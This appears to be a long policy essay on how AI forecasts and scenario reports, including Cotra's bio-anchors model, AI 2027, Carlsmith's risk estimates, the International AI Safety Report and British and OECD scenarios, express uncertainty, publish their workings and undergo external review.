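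The difference matters to anyone making a decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government could spend $10 billion now on preparing for a sudden speed-up in AI research, for example on inspectors, secure data centres and emergency plans. The preparation would prevent $100 billion of damage if the speed-up came and would be wasted if it didn't, so it is worth buying when the chance of a speed-up is above 10%. At 1%, it would prevent $1 billion of damage on average, and at 20%, it would prevent $20 billion.

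### Five kinds of hedging

An author's own credence is the most direct answer to the official's question. The official can check whether a number such as Carlsmith's 5% or one of Forethought's probabilities is above or below 10%. If the claim has a deadline, people can also check later how good the author's judgement was. But a credence is one person's judgement, and the official has to decide how far to trust it.

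A model's output range shows how much the result changes when its inputs vary. An official who doubts an input can change it and see whether the answer crosses 10%, which isn't possible with a probability given without a model. The range doesn't cover the chance that the model is wrong or leaves something out. Lifland allowed for that chance by forecasting a later date for a superhuman coder than either of his models gave.

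A calibrated word has a published numerical meaning. For example, an organization might define "unlikely" as a chance of no more than 33%. Ordinary hedges such as "could" have no fixed meaning, so an official who reads that AI "could" greatly accelerate research learns only that the writer thinks it is possible.

Some writers report how far experts disagree without choosing between them. If every expert's estimate is above 10%, even a wide disagreement doesn't affect the $10 billion decision. If the estimates fall on both sides of 10%, the official needs to know why. The share of experts who worry about a risk is not the probability of that risk, though. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research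 as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That doesn't mean the chance of disaster is 80%, because someone who puts the chance at 2% can still call a risk severe and urgent. The researchers mostly agreed that AI would turn from an assistant into an autonomous developer, but they made different predictions about what would happen after that.

If the scenarios have no probabilities, the official can check how the programme would work in each one, and perhaps improve it, but can't tell whether it is worth $10 billion.

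### Three editions of the international report

Each of the three long editions of the *International AI Safety Report* has discussed whether AI will speed up its own development. The interim report of May 2024 gave the question one paragraph. It noted that AI was already helping with programming and with choosing training data, and that the effect on progress would become harder to predict as AI improved. It also reported that different experts thought AI in general might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly.

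The January 2025 edition could cite an experiment in which AI agents did better than expert engineers on AI research tasks when both had two hours, but worse when both had eight. It called the overall effect on the pace of progress "understudied". Neither edition's chapter on capabilities gave a probability for a speed-up, whether the writers' own or anyone else's.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues still gave no probability of their own, but they quoted other people's. Bengio wrote in his foreword that they had used new work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute to present more specific scenarios and forecasts. They cited a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that six years of AI progress would be compressed into two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and "superforecasters", generalists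 with an excellent record of predicting events, gave 8%.

With a threshold of 10%, the experts' figure would justify buying the programme but the superforecasters' figure would not, so it matters where the two figures came from.

### How the pilot study worked

METR (2025) ran the pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. Only eight experts and ten superforecasters took part. The superforecasters had either finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency or been very accurate on a public forecasting site. All the experts had some experience forecasting AI, but only five had a relevant higher degree or research experience in machine learning. METR warned that the eight experts weren't representative of AI experts in general.

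Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. Effective compute, as in Cotra's forecast, counts better algorithms as well as more computation.

That is a very demanding test. When Alexander examined Cotra's forecast, he used a growth rate for effective compute of 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, it would have grown about 1.5 million-fold over those six years. Repeating that in two years would require growth of more than 1,200-fold a year. Nobody can measure such a jump directly, because few tests suit both a weak model and a vastly better one. The organisers therefore asked participants to imagine a panel of experts comparing the models' economic value.

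METR also asked participants how particular test results would change their estimates. They thought AI beating people on RE-Bench, METR's set of day-long research tasks, would mean little because many already expected this by 2027. At least one group thought a result on open-ended projects that take people a month would be more informative.

| | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
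| Threefold speed-up before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

If AI succeeded at month-long projects, the experts and superforecasters would nearly agree, and either group's estimate would be a reason to buy the programme. Their estimates differed by a factor of at least 36 for extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. They still disagreed when METR asked them to assume a threefold or even tenfold speed-up. The experts generally thought a threefold speed-up implied artificial general intelligence. The superforecasters were split on that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst effects.

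This second disagreement matters more for policy because the $10 billion programme is worth funding only if a speed-up does great damage, which the example assumes and the superforecasters doubted.

Bengio and colleagues left this gap out of their chapter on future capabilities. They kept the word "pilot" but omitted the number of participants and the 2029 deadline. They also wrote that "forecasters' estimates" rose to 18% if AI did better than people on month-long projects, but only the superforecasters' median did. A reader who applied the sentence to both groups would conclude that the experts had become less worried.

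### Whose number should an official use?

One way to choose between 8% and 20% is to check which group has been more accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. By mid-2025, 38 of the nearer-term questions had been resolved. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups had done about equally well overall. That record gives an official no strong reason to prefer either number, and accuracy on short-term questions may not carry over to an event without precedent.

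The official could also take an average, but a single figure would hide how unsure everyone is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in forecasts from a panel the institute surveys regularly came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Two medians such as 20% and 8% show neither how unsure each person was nor how much people within each group differed. METR cautioned that participants in the pilot disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions, which made some of the summary figures fragile. With eight experts, inviting one or two different people could have moved a median across the 10% line.

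The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked its regular panel about AI's effect on AI research, and *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers that round. Unlike a pilot, a repeated survey lets officials see whether opinions change as evidence comes in.

Other writers on the question still use words instead of probabilities. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) says AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research work within a few years. Its summary says only that preliminary evidence suggests this "could" compress years of progress into months, and that much uncertainty remains. A reader can't tell whether that means 8% or 60%. The paper's first recommendation, that governments get a better view of how far companies have automated their research, would be sensible at either probability.

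### The OECD's four trajectories

The scenarios in the 2026 international report come from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026). The paper describes four ways AI might develop and gives a historical parallel for each.

| Trajectory | AI in 2030 | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
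| Progress slows | Works as a useful assistant on clearly defined tasks | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Completes many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Computer chips, whose power doubled every two years for decades |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at most or all mental tasks | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

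Hobbs and colleagues made the trajectories more specific by scoring AI on nine abilities, from language to robotics, with 5 being roughly human level. Problem solving, for example, scored 2 in 2025 and would reach 4 if progress continues or 5 if it accelerates. They also described variants in which some abilities lag behind, such as a "Forgetful AI" that reasons well but can't retain what it learns.

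They set out the evidence for and against each trajectory. They noted in favour of acceleration that programmers already use AI widely and that it has found better algorithms for developing AI. The evidence against was that research might run short of energy or computing power for experiments, and that new ideas might get harder to find. This gives readers some evidence for their own estimates, which a story alone doesn't.

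To work out what AI might do in 2030, Hobbs and colleagues extended METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. In the "continues" case, the doubling time stays the same. In the "accelerates" case, each doubling is 10% faster than the last, which is essentially the superexponential curve from the *AI 2027* timelines model. Lifland and Jurkovic had put probabilities on that curve, but Hobbs and colleagues didn't.

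They said the future of AI was too uncertain to assign probabilities to the four trajectories, and that the evidence didn't allow them to discount any. They also asked nine experts what level of performance to expect in 2030, and the answers matched the two middle trajectories, "slows" and "continues". Some of the experts also found a plateau plausible, and some found superintelligence plausible. All nine considered a wide range of outcomes possible.

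The paper gives some information about likelihood in a short chapter near the end. The executive summary leaves it out and reports only that the experts' views were consistent with all four scenarios being plausible. Bengio and colleagues also left it out when they reprinted the scenarios, and wrote that there was little expert consensus on which trajectory was most likely. An official who reads only the international report would have no reason to treat the middle two scenarios differently from the extremes.

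The reprinted scenarios also add less independent support than they seem to, because seven of the nine experts worked on the international report, Bengio as its chair and six as senior advisers. Their views reached officials through both the report and the OECD paper it cites.

### Five scenarios from the British government

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers and officials, published its own scenarios for 2030. It built them from six "critical uncertainties", factors that matter greatly for the future of AI and that nobody can predict well. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six.

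| Scenario | Capability | Wide access to AI | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

AI has the same abilities in the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, but it mostly helps workers in the first and mostly replaces them in the second. A ministry planning for unemployment may learn more from that contrast than from a forecast of AI's abilities.

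The method dates from 2023, when the office chose two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 combinations. Staff compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. More than 70 experts contributed to the original set.

For the 2026 edition, the office made job displacement a separate, sixth uncertainty, because the old version mixed up how widely people use AI with how it affects jobs. With two extremes each, six uncertainties would allow 64 combinations. The office rewrote all the scenarios but kept many of their themes, except in Augmented Growth, where it added entirely new themes to balance risks with opportunities.

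AI helps with AI research in all five scenarios. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, it speeds up the work without fully automating it. In the next two, AI does a large share of the research, but shortages of computing power and good data reduce the returns. Automated research sets off rapid self-improvement only in Take-Off, where AI outperforms experts at nearly every mental task from 2029.

### Why the office ruled out likelihoods

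The Government Office for Science treated the likelihood of each scenario as out of scope. Its main argument is about "deep uncertainty", where people don't know the outcomes or even the range of possibilities. A casino, by contrast, faces ordinary risk because it knows every number on the roulette wheel and the odds of each. Deep uncertainty, in the office's words, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities", but scenarios can still help officials find actions that work in several futures.

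Giving the five scenarios probabilities that add up to 100% would also make little sense, because the scenarios overlap and the real future may combine parts of several or move from one to another. The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can use them to test different policies. A probability given to any of them would therefore assume that the government does nothing, and would not measure how likely that future is once the government's actions are taken into account.

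These are good reasons not to give a probability for a whole scenario, but they don't rule out giving probabilities for its parts. For example, the office could have estimated the chance that AI will outperform experts at nearly all mental tasks by 2030. That will either happen or not, and British policy probably has little influence on it.

The claim about data is also too strong. The office rewrote its evidence because AI had advanced so much since 2023, and the new evidence narrowed the range of futures it considers. Even the lowest capability score now means AI substantially better than that of 2026. The British set therefore has no counterpart to the OECD's "stalls" trajectory, in which AI stays at about its 2025 level. Leaving that trajectory out may well be right, but it is a judgement about how likely it is that AI will stall.

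The office makes more such judgements in its key findings. It writes that AI will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030, and that it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI. The second judgement implies that the office considers Open Frontier, in which many companies and countries compete at that level, less likely than the other scenarios taken together. The office asks readers not to treat the findings as predictions, but "expected to remain highly concentrated" is hard to read any other way.

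### The case for giving numbers anyway

Dardaman and Gupta (2023) argued for explicit forecasts in *Asking Better Questions*. They argued that organisations that can't estimate how AI will advance can only react to each change, and that forecasting should be the "first line of defense" for policymakers.

A forecaster can also object that officials who get no probabilities will supply their own. Whoever decides about the $10 billion programme will treat the chance of a speed-up as either above or below 10%, and colleagues can challenge that estimate only if it is written down. Some officials might count the scenarios. One of the five British futures contains a runaway speed-up, as does one of the OECD's four, so they would get 20% or 25%. Neither figure measures how likely a speed-up is, because the British experts voted for variety and the OECD's staff were describing the range of what might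 happen.

This objection seems right when the choice depends on a threshold. It is weaker when officials can redesign the choice, because scenarios can help them do that. The Government Office for Science tells planners to ask what they would need to monitor to know which future they were heading towards. The METR pilot suggests they could monitor whether AI can beat people at month-long research projects.

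Suppose the government spends $1 billion on watching for that sign, and the other $9 billion only if it appears. If it does, even the superforecasters would put the chance of a speed-up at 18%, so the remaining $9 billion would prevent $18 billion of damage on average. The monitoring is worth its cost if the chance of seeing the sign is more than about one in nine. The government no longer has to choose between 8% and 20%, as long as the sign comes early enough to leave time for the rest of the programme. Scenarios can suggest a plan like this, but the government still needs probabilities to work out whether it is worth the money.

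### The climate panel's vocabulary

Reports for many governments can express likelihood in a fixed set of words, instead of using percentages from a few forecasters or scenarios with no likelihoods. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors such a list. The last column applies the IPCC's words to the $10 billion programme.

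| Term | Probability | Is the programme worth buying? |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Yes |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Yes |
| Likely | 66–100% | Yes |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Yes |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unclear |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | No |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | No |

The ranges overlap, so authors can choose a broad term when the evidence doesn't support a narrow one. On this scale, the superforecasters in the METR pilot thought a speed-up before 2029 "very unlikely", while the experts thought it only "unlikely". Authors who couldn't settle that disagreement could still agree on "unlikely". Officials would then learn that a speed-up is not the expected outcome, but they would also need the two medians to decide whether to spend the money.

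Words like "likely" are more informative when each has a fixed probability range. Bengio and colleagues write that energy shortages will "likely not" stop the growth of computing power before the end of the decade. On the IPCC's scale, that would mean at least a 66% chance that shortages won't stop it, and critics could ask whether the evidence supports that figure.

Readers don't always interpret these words as intended, though. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked volunteers in 24 countries to interpret sentences from the panel's reports. People tended to place the terms closer to 50% than the panel intended, reading "very likely" as less probable and "very unlikely" as more probable. Their interpretations came closer to the official meaning when the sentences included the numerical range next to the word. An official who reads only "very unlikely" might therefore assume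 a chance above 10% and fund a programme that the estimate doesn't justify. Printing "very unlikely (0–10%)" would reduce that risk with little extra effort.

In its 2010 guidelines, the panel also asks authors to rate their confidence in a statement on a second scale, from very low to very high, based on the evidence and on how far researchers agree. *ClimateX* (2023), which uses the panel's statements to test language models, cites an analysis showing that authors across the panel's chapters widely adopted this scale. Under guidance for American intelligence agencies, reproduced in *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021), analysts likewise state how likely an event is and, separately, whether they have high, moderate or low confidence in the sources and reasoning behind that judgement.

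Separate scales for likelihood and confidence would suit the question of AI research well. "Unlikely, with low confidence" describes the state of the evidence better than "20%" alone, which could be based on a thousand past cases or on the opinions of eight people. Officials can also see from the low confidence rating that better evidence might change the estimate, so monitoring could be worth paying for.

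The climate panel largely leaves statements with very low confidence out of its final reports, according to *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025). Copying this practice would be a mistake. Climate scientists have plenty of better-supported findings to publish instead, but Bengio and colleagues chose to concentrate on the risks that are least understood scientifically, and they describe the empirical understanding of AI automating its own research as minimal. If they followed the climate panel, they might have to drop the speed-up question, even though the $10 billion decision would still depend on it.

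## Appendices, published code and summaries

An appendix can help an official who doubts a number in a report, such as a probability or a growth rate. It can contain the calculation, so that the official can change an input and get a new answer, or show the sources, so that they can find out where a figure came from. It can also hold technical material that would slow down a reader in a hurry. The calculation and the sources can't replace each other, because even a long list of references doesn't let a reader try a different growth rate, and code doesn't show why its author chose 30%.

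### What came with the forecasts

Cotra shared her 2020 draft as an open folder. According to *Draft report on AI timelines*, the research nonprofit Ought had connected her Python model to its forecasting platform, Elicit, so readers could see what others had entered for the same inputs. A spreadsheet let readers set algorithmic progress separately for each anchor. Cotra warned that there might well be errors.

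The draft's results were easy to recompute, but the text was slow to read. Epoch AI thought few people had read all of it or knew its assumptions. Karnofsky, Alexander and Epoch AI did much of the work of making it readable by writing shorter explanations.

Epoch AI publishes its data separately from its forecasts, so people who reject the forecasts can still use the data, as Crox did when he updated Davidson's model. It also released a website for running GATE and the code for its 2030 study.

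*AI 2027* explains its reasoning in five supplements, and the code for its timelines model is public. The model that replaced it has a website where readers can change the settings and choose whether to base the forecast on coding uplift, revenue or time horizons. A separate page runs the simple version of the uplift method, which has three inputs.

### A reader who doubts one input

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander reprinted Cotra's explanation of her 2020 figure for algorithmic efficiency. Cotra's main source was a study that measured how much computation six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. The best 2019 model needed 1/44 as much computation as AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

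Cotra assumed slower progress than that, with a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a simple image test but not on a transformative model that nobody has built. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment.

A reader who trusted the study but not the adjustment could restore the study's original rate. The table does this in a simplified version of the model, where effective compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, Alexander's rough estimate. Everything except algorithmic efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year, as in the forecast rates he compared. This version leaves out the slower growth in spending that Cotra expected after 2025, so its dates are earlier than hers.

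| Source of the rate | Growth in algorithmic efficiency a year | Growth in effective compute a year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's adjusted estimate | 1.3-fold | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| The image study, unadjusted | 1.7-fold | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| Epoch AI's later figure | 3-fold | 8.3-fold | 13 |

Looking up the source would have moved the reader's date by only four years. The threefold rate came from later research on the most advanced models. It found that measured progress can differ about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one. In 2020 the reader could have learned that the estimate relied on six image models. That was a good reason to try a wide range of values, but it didn't show which value was right.

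Readers with the spreadsheet can also recompute the estimates to see which doubts don't matter. Many critics attacked the stranger anchors, such as the one based on evolution. According to Alexander, the estimates barely change if you drop every anchor except the human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days.

A reader who rejects the comparison with brains altogether can't fix the model by changing a single input. Epoch AI's staff dealt with this by building a different model, the "Direct Approach", in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that this model uses scaling laws, the measured relations between a model's training compute and its performance, to set an upper bound on the compute that transformative AI needs. The Direct Approach still combines this bound with projections of investment, hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency,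 so a reader can reject the biological half of Cotra's model and still use the other half.

The next table gives the same doubt, about how fast AI software improves, to readers of the later documents.

| Document | What the reader can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GATE | Change how much software research achieves | A new path for the world economy |
| The model that followed *AI 2027* | Change how quickly AI's help with coding grows | A new date, but the same story |
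| 2026 international report | Look up a 2024 study | No new answer |
| 2026 British scenarios | Read the evidence in an annex | No new answer without rewriting a scenario |

The *AI 2027* team's model calculates some software progress itself, so the reader has to change an input to that calculation. Kokotajlo assumed that coding uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, which gave a date of about May 2028 in the simple version. The surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of about 3.6 months if their bias hasn't grown. A reader who trusts the surveys can enter that figure and get late 2027.

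Bengio and colleagues write in the international report that algorithmic efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year. Whenever their chapter on future capabilities cites a source for this rate, it cites the same 2024 study. Readers can find and judge that study, but the chapter has no calculation they could use to see how a different rate would change the forecast for 2030.

### How the layers of the international report fit together

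The 2026 international report lets readers choose how much detail to read. It opens with a page of key developments and a three-page executive summary. An extended summary for policymakers leaves out most of the references. In the full report, each section starts with a box of key information, and the chapter on future capabilities ends with a technical supplement. The full report is about 220 pages long, and roughly the last 60 pages list some 1,450 references. Asterisks mark sources from AI companies, which is useful when a company is describing its own product.

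This arrangement works if each layer is a shorter version of the one below it, but the layers give different figures for the growth of training compute by 2030. The key information box gives 125-fold, the main text 3,000-fold and the technical supplement 10,000-fold. The executive summary gives no figure, and an official who has read only the box won't know that the other figures exist.

The box also presents the two- to sixfold figure for algorithmic efficiency as a projection for the coming years, while the main text gives it as a measurement of past progress. The best single estimate, threefold, appears only near the end of the chapter, in a passage on why such estimates are uncertain. Someone who reads just the box might reasonably take the middle of the range, fourfold, which would overstate the gain by a factor of about three when compounded over four years.

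The executive summary has no references or section numbers beside its claims. For example, it says that an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition. A reader who wants to know which competition has to search the section on cyberattacks for the figure. Following Muehlhauser's advice to link each takeaway to the section that supports it would have solved this and added almost no length.

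The technical supplement does its job well, explaining scaling laws, sources of training data, power, chips and two difficult tests in about three pages. It also warns that scaling laws predict technical measures of performance, not how useful or profitable a model will be. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued even though it had improved as the laws predicted. An official might need this warning more than an engineer would, but the executive summary mentions hundreds of billions of dollars in planned data centres without it.

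### The British annexes

The Government Office for Science published its 2026 scenarios with three annexes. Annex A groups the five scenarios' descriptions of AI's abilities into three trajectories, so that a policy team can compare them or use one without the rest of a scenario. Annex B divides the six critical uncertainties into 28 smaller ones, summarises the evidence, and describes how the uncertainties affect each other. Annex C lists what changed since the previous edition.

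Annex B also has a table of economic assumptions, the part closest to model inputs. Businesses adopt AI at the pace of electrification in Slow Burn, of the internet in Open Frontier and of smartphones in Augmented Growth. The table gives no growth rates, only descriptions: a "modest" uplift in Slow Burn, an "economic boom" in Augmented Growth and "reduced" growth in Transformation Economy. A Treasury economist who expects slower adoption therefore can't calculate how much smaller the boom would be. The office says other government teams are working on more detailed analysis.

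Readers can still use the sources to check some claims. In its introduction, the office writes, citing METR, that the length of tasks AI can complete half the time rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. In Annex B, the office writes that the length doubles roughly every seven months, citing two sources from 2025. At that rate, 4 minutes would have become about 40 minutes by February 2026. The 12-hour figure is uncertain, but not by enough to close this gap. A policy team that based its projections on Annex B would expect much slower progress than the introduction describes.

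Annex C contains a smaller inconsistency. It records that the access score in Slow Burn rose from 1 to 2, but the scenario itself lists the score as 3. Readers can't tell what difference the error makes, because nothing in the document is calculated from the scores.

The scenarios can still be changed, as the Department of Health and Social Care did for its own planning. It treated advanced AI as a starting assumption rather than an uncertainty. It kept the three scenarios with the most capable AI, extended them further into the future, and tested the result in interviews with clinicians, regulators and people from the AI industry. This is the closest a reader of the British document can come to changing an input and seeing a new answer. But the new answer depends on whom the department interviewed and how its staff interpreted what they heard, so another team could make the same change and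 reach a different conclusion.

### Does all this earn a report more trust than it deserves?

Supporting material can impress people who never look at it. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander joked about Open Philanthropy calling Cotra's report "informal" when it was 169 pages long and likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. The online critic Nostalgebraist argued that a model can look complicated and still depend on one or two inputs, which in this case were rough guesses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the model as fragile because modest changes to its inputs can move the forecast date by decades. A reader who sees a spreadsheet, a Python program and six anchors may assume that those inputs are well established.

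Long reference lists can have the same effect. They show how widely the writers read, but not how well the evidence supports any particular number. The international report's range for algorithmic efficiency comes from one study, although the report has some 1,450 references.

The usual argument for publishing appendices and code is that people can correct only what they can see. Nostalgebraist could point to the weak estimate of algorithmic progress because Cotra had disclosed how little work lay behind it. Outsiders likewise needed the code of the *AI 2027* timelines model to test it. If Cotra had published only her median of 2050, critics could have called it too late or too early, but they couldn't have traced the error to one growth rate and kept the rest of the model.

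Errors can remain uncorrected for years even when the workings are published. Nostalgebraist raised algorithmic progress almost as an aside, in a critique mainly about hardware. Hobbhahn guessed in 2022 that the rate was too low, but Crox's recalculation came only in 2025. For most of that time, people who quoted the forecast also repeated the error.

Even so, the reply seems stronger than the objection. Leaving out the workings wouldn't make a report less persuasive to people who don't check them. The 125-fold figure in the international report's box appears in an official document without a calculation, so an official is less likely to notice a problem there than in Cotra's spreadsheet. A weak input also isn't a reason to ignore a forecast and assume that nothing unusual will happen. When Crox replaced the weak inputs in Davidson's version, the predicted arrival of AI moved earlier.

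The objection does show that authors should say, next to the headline result, which inputs matter most. Cotra discussed this and gave readers tools to explore it, but few people use such tools. In the simplified version above, one sentence would have been enough, such as "If algorithmic efficiency triples each year instead of growing by 30%, the wait falls from 22 years to 13."

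## External review: from named critics to national panels

A published calculation may go unchecked. External review, in which people outside the organization that wrote a report comment on it, ensures that at least a few people check the calculations.

Authors, publishers and sponsors ask for reviews for different reasons. An author may want to find out what is wrong with an argument, and can ignore the answer. A publisher may want to release a report under its name only after reviewers are satisfied. A sponsor may want legitimacy, so that people who will never check the report themselves, such as ministers in 30 countries, have a reason to accept it as a fair starting point. A harsh critic is the best reviewer for an author who wants to find mistakes, but a review meant to reassure governments needs reviewers those governments trust.

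It helps to ask of each review who chose the reviewers, whether outsiders can read the comments, and who had the last word.

| Document | Who chose the reviewers | Can outsiders read the comments? | Who had the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's report | Open Philanthropy, and a forecasting company | Yes, all but one review | Carlsmith |
| RAND's research reports | RAND | Not normally | RAND |
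| *AI 2027* | The authors, then anyone who wanted to try | Only what critics posted themselves | The authors |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Governments for the panel, the Chair and secretariat for the rest | Only recorded dissents | The Chair |
| The climate panel's summary | Governments take part themselves | Yes, written comments on drafts | Governments, jointly with the scientists |

### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

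Open Philanthropy asked people from several fields to review Carlsmith's draft and give their own probabilities. Twelve let it publish their reviews, which it put online with some of Carlsmith's replies and a table of the reviewers' probabilities and main objections. Ten gave their names, including Soares, Kokotajlo and the philosophers David Thorstad and David Wallace. The other two, a software engineer and an academic computer scientist, stayed anonymous. An economist who studies AI also wrote a review but kept it private.

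It later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to collect reviews from 21 superforecasters. The table compares their median credences from May 2023 with Carlsmith's original ones.

| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced planning systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
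| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows into the disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters found Carlsmith's first three premises more likely than he did, and the last three much less likely. Their medians multiply to 42% for the first three, twice his 21%, and to 0.5% for the last three, compared with his 25%. The widest gap is on the fifth premise, where his credence is eight times theirs. This suggests they thought people might well build dangerous systems but expected someone to contain the damage before it became permanent.

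The sixth premise, that a permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, depends partly on one's values, and a good record of predicting elections doesn't obviously help with that. If the superforecasters had shared Carlsmith's 95% estimate for this premise, the product of their medians would have more than doubled.

That product is 0.2%, although the group's overall figure is 1%. The median of many people's totals needn't equal the product of their medians, so readers can't recompute the group's answer from the table as they can Carlsmith's. The wording of the questions may also have affected the answers. In a separate part of the survey, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it came, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4%, though the later deadline explains some of the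 increase.

Individual reviewers were much further apart than these medians. Thorstad put the total at about 0.00002%, or one in five million, and Soares put it at 77%. The method was also disputed, and Good Judgment added a question about the multiple-stage fallacy to its survey.

Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he didn't know how far to defer to bare numbers about the distant future, where forecasters have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people thought the risk was lower than he did. That is a good reason to move so little, as long as he had guessed roughly how much lower. Readers may have gained more from the reviews than Carlsmith did, because anyone who quotes his 5% can use them to see which premises to argue about.

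### RAND and AI 2027

RAND's research reports must pass peer review, which RAND itself arranges, before publication. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had no power to block Carlsmith's report. Readers of a RAND report learn that it passed, but they normally can't see what the reviewers objected to or what the staff changed.

A review that a report must pass before publication helps an official who has no time to read twelve reviews, but it is less useful for judging a particular number. For example, RAND's 2025 projection of AI's power needs gives only a single figure for 2030 in its key findings, despite the wide range of possible growth rates. People outside RAND can't tell whether a reviewer asked for a range, so they can't trust the figure more for having survived that objection.

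The *AI 2027* team relied on informal comments on drafts and a cash bounty for errors, without requiring reviewers' approval or publishing their reviews. The draft readers didn't catch the coding bug whose symptom titotal later spotted. The bounty reached people whom the team would never have thought to ask, but the team decided what counted as an error. That works well for a wrong formula but badly for a critic who thinks the whole approach is mistaken, because the critic has to persuade the team of this to get paid.

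### How the international report handles comments

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the original procedures for the report that Bengio chairs. The Chair appoints the writers and senior advisers and has the final say on scope and content, down to the wording. Governments choose the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which originally had one member for each country at the Bletchley summit and one for the United Nations. The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanked its members for helping to shape the interim report's scope and for commenting on the full draft.

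By the 2026 edition, review had more stages. Outside specialists read early drafts on their own subjects. A combined draft then went to the panel, to 24 senior advisers, and to companies and civil society groups. The writers and the Chair decided which comments to use. Bengio and colleagues list about 70 informal reviewers, 18 companies and about 30 civil society groups. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses.

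The UK government says the 2025 edition had "no industry or government influence over the content". It also says the Chair and writers considered all feedback, including valuable comments from industry leaders, and used it where needed. Taken literally, these statements conflict, because a comment that changes a sentence has influenced the content. The procedures do support the narrower claim that no company or government had a veto.

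Despite its many reviewers, the 2026 edition gave three different figures for the growth of training compute by 2030. Sevilla, whose organisation supplied many of the underlying figures, is on the list of informal reviewers. The list doesn't show which chapters each person read, or whether someone objected and the writers disagreed. When a hundred people comment on a 220-page document, each can reasonably assume that somebody else is checking the numbers.

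### Has anyone recorded a dissent?

When panel members disagree about the text, the Chair and secretariat first try to reach a consensus. If they can't, the Chair decides. The secretariat then shows the panel a near-final version, and members who still disagree can record their views in a footnote or an appendix. The 2024 procedures formally covered only the first two publications, but the British government still described this option in July 2025, while the second full report was being prepared.

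At least one panel member has recorded a dissent. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, has two notes in a section called "Differing views" near the end of the interim report. The full reports of 2025 and 2026 have no such section, so panel members could have recorded a dissent there only in footnotes.

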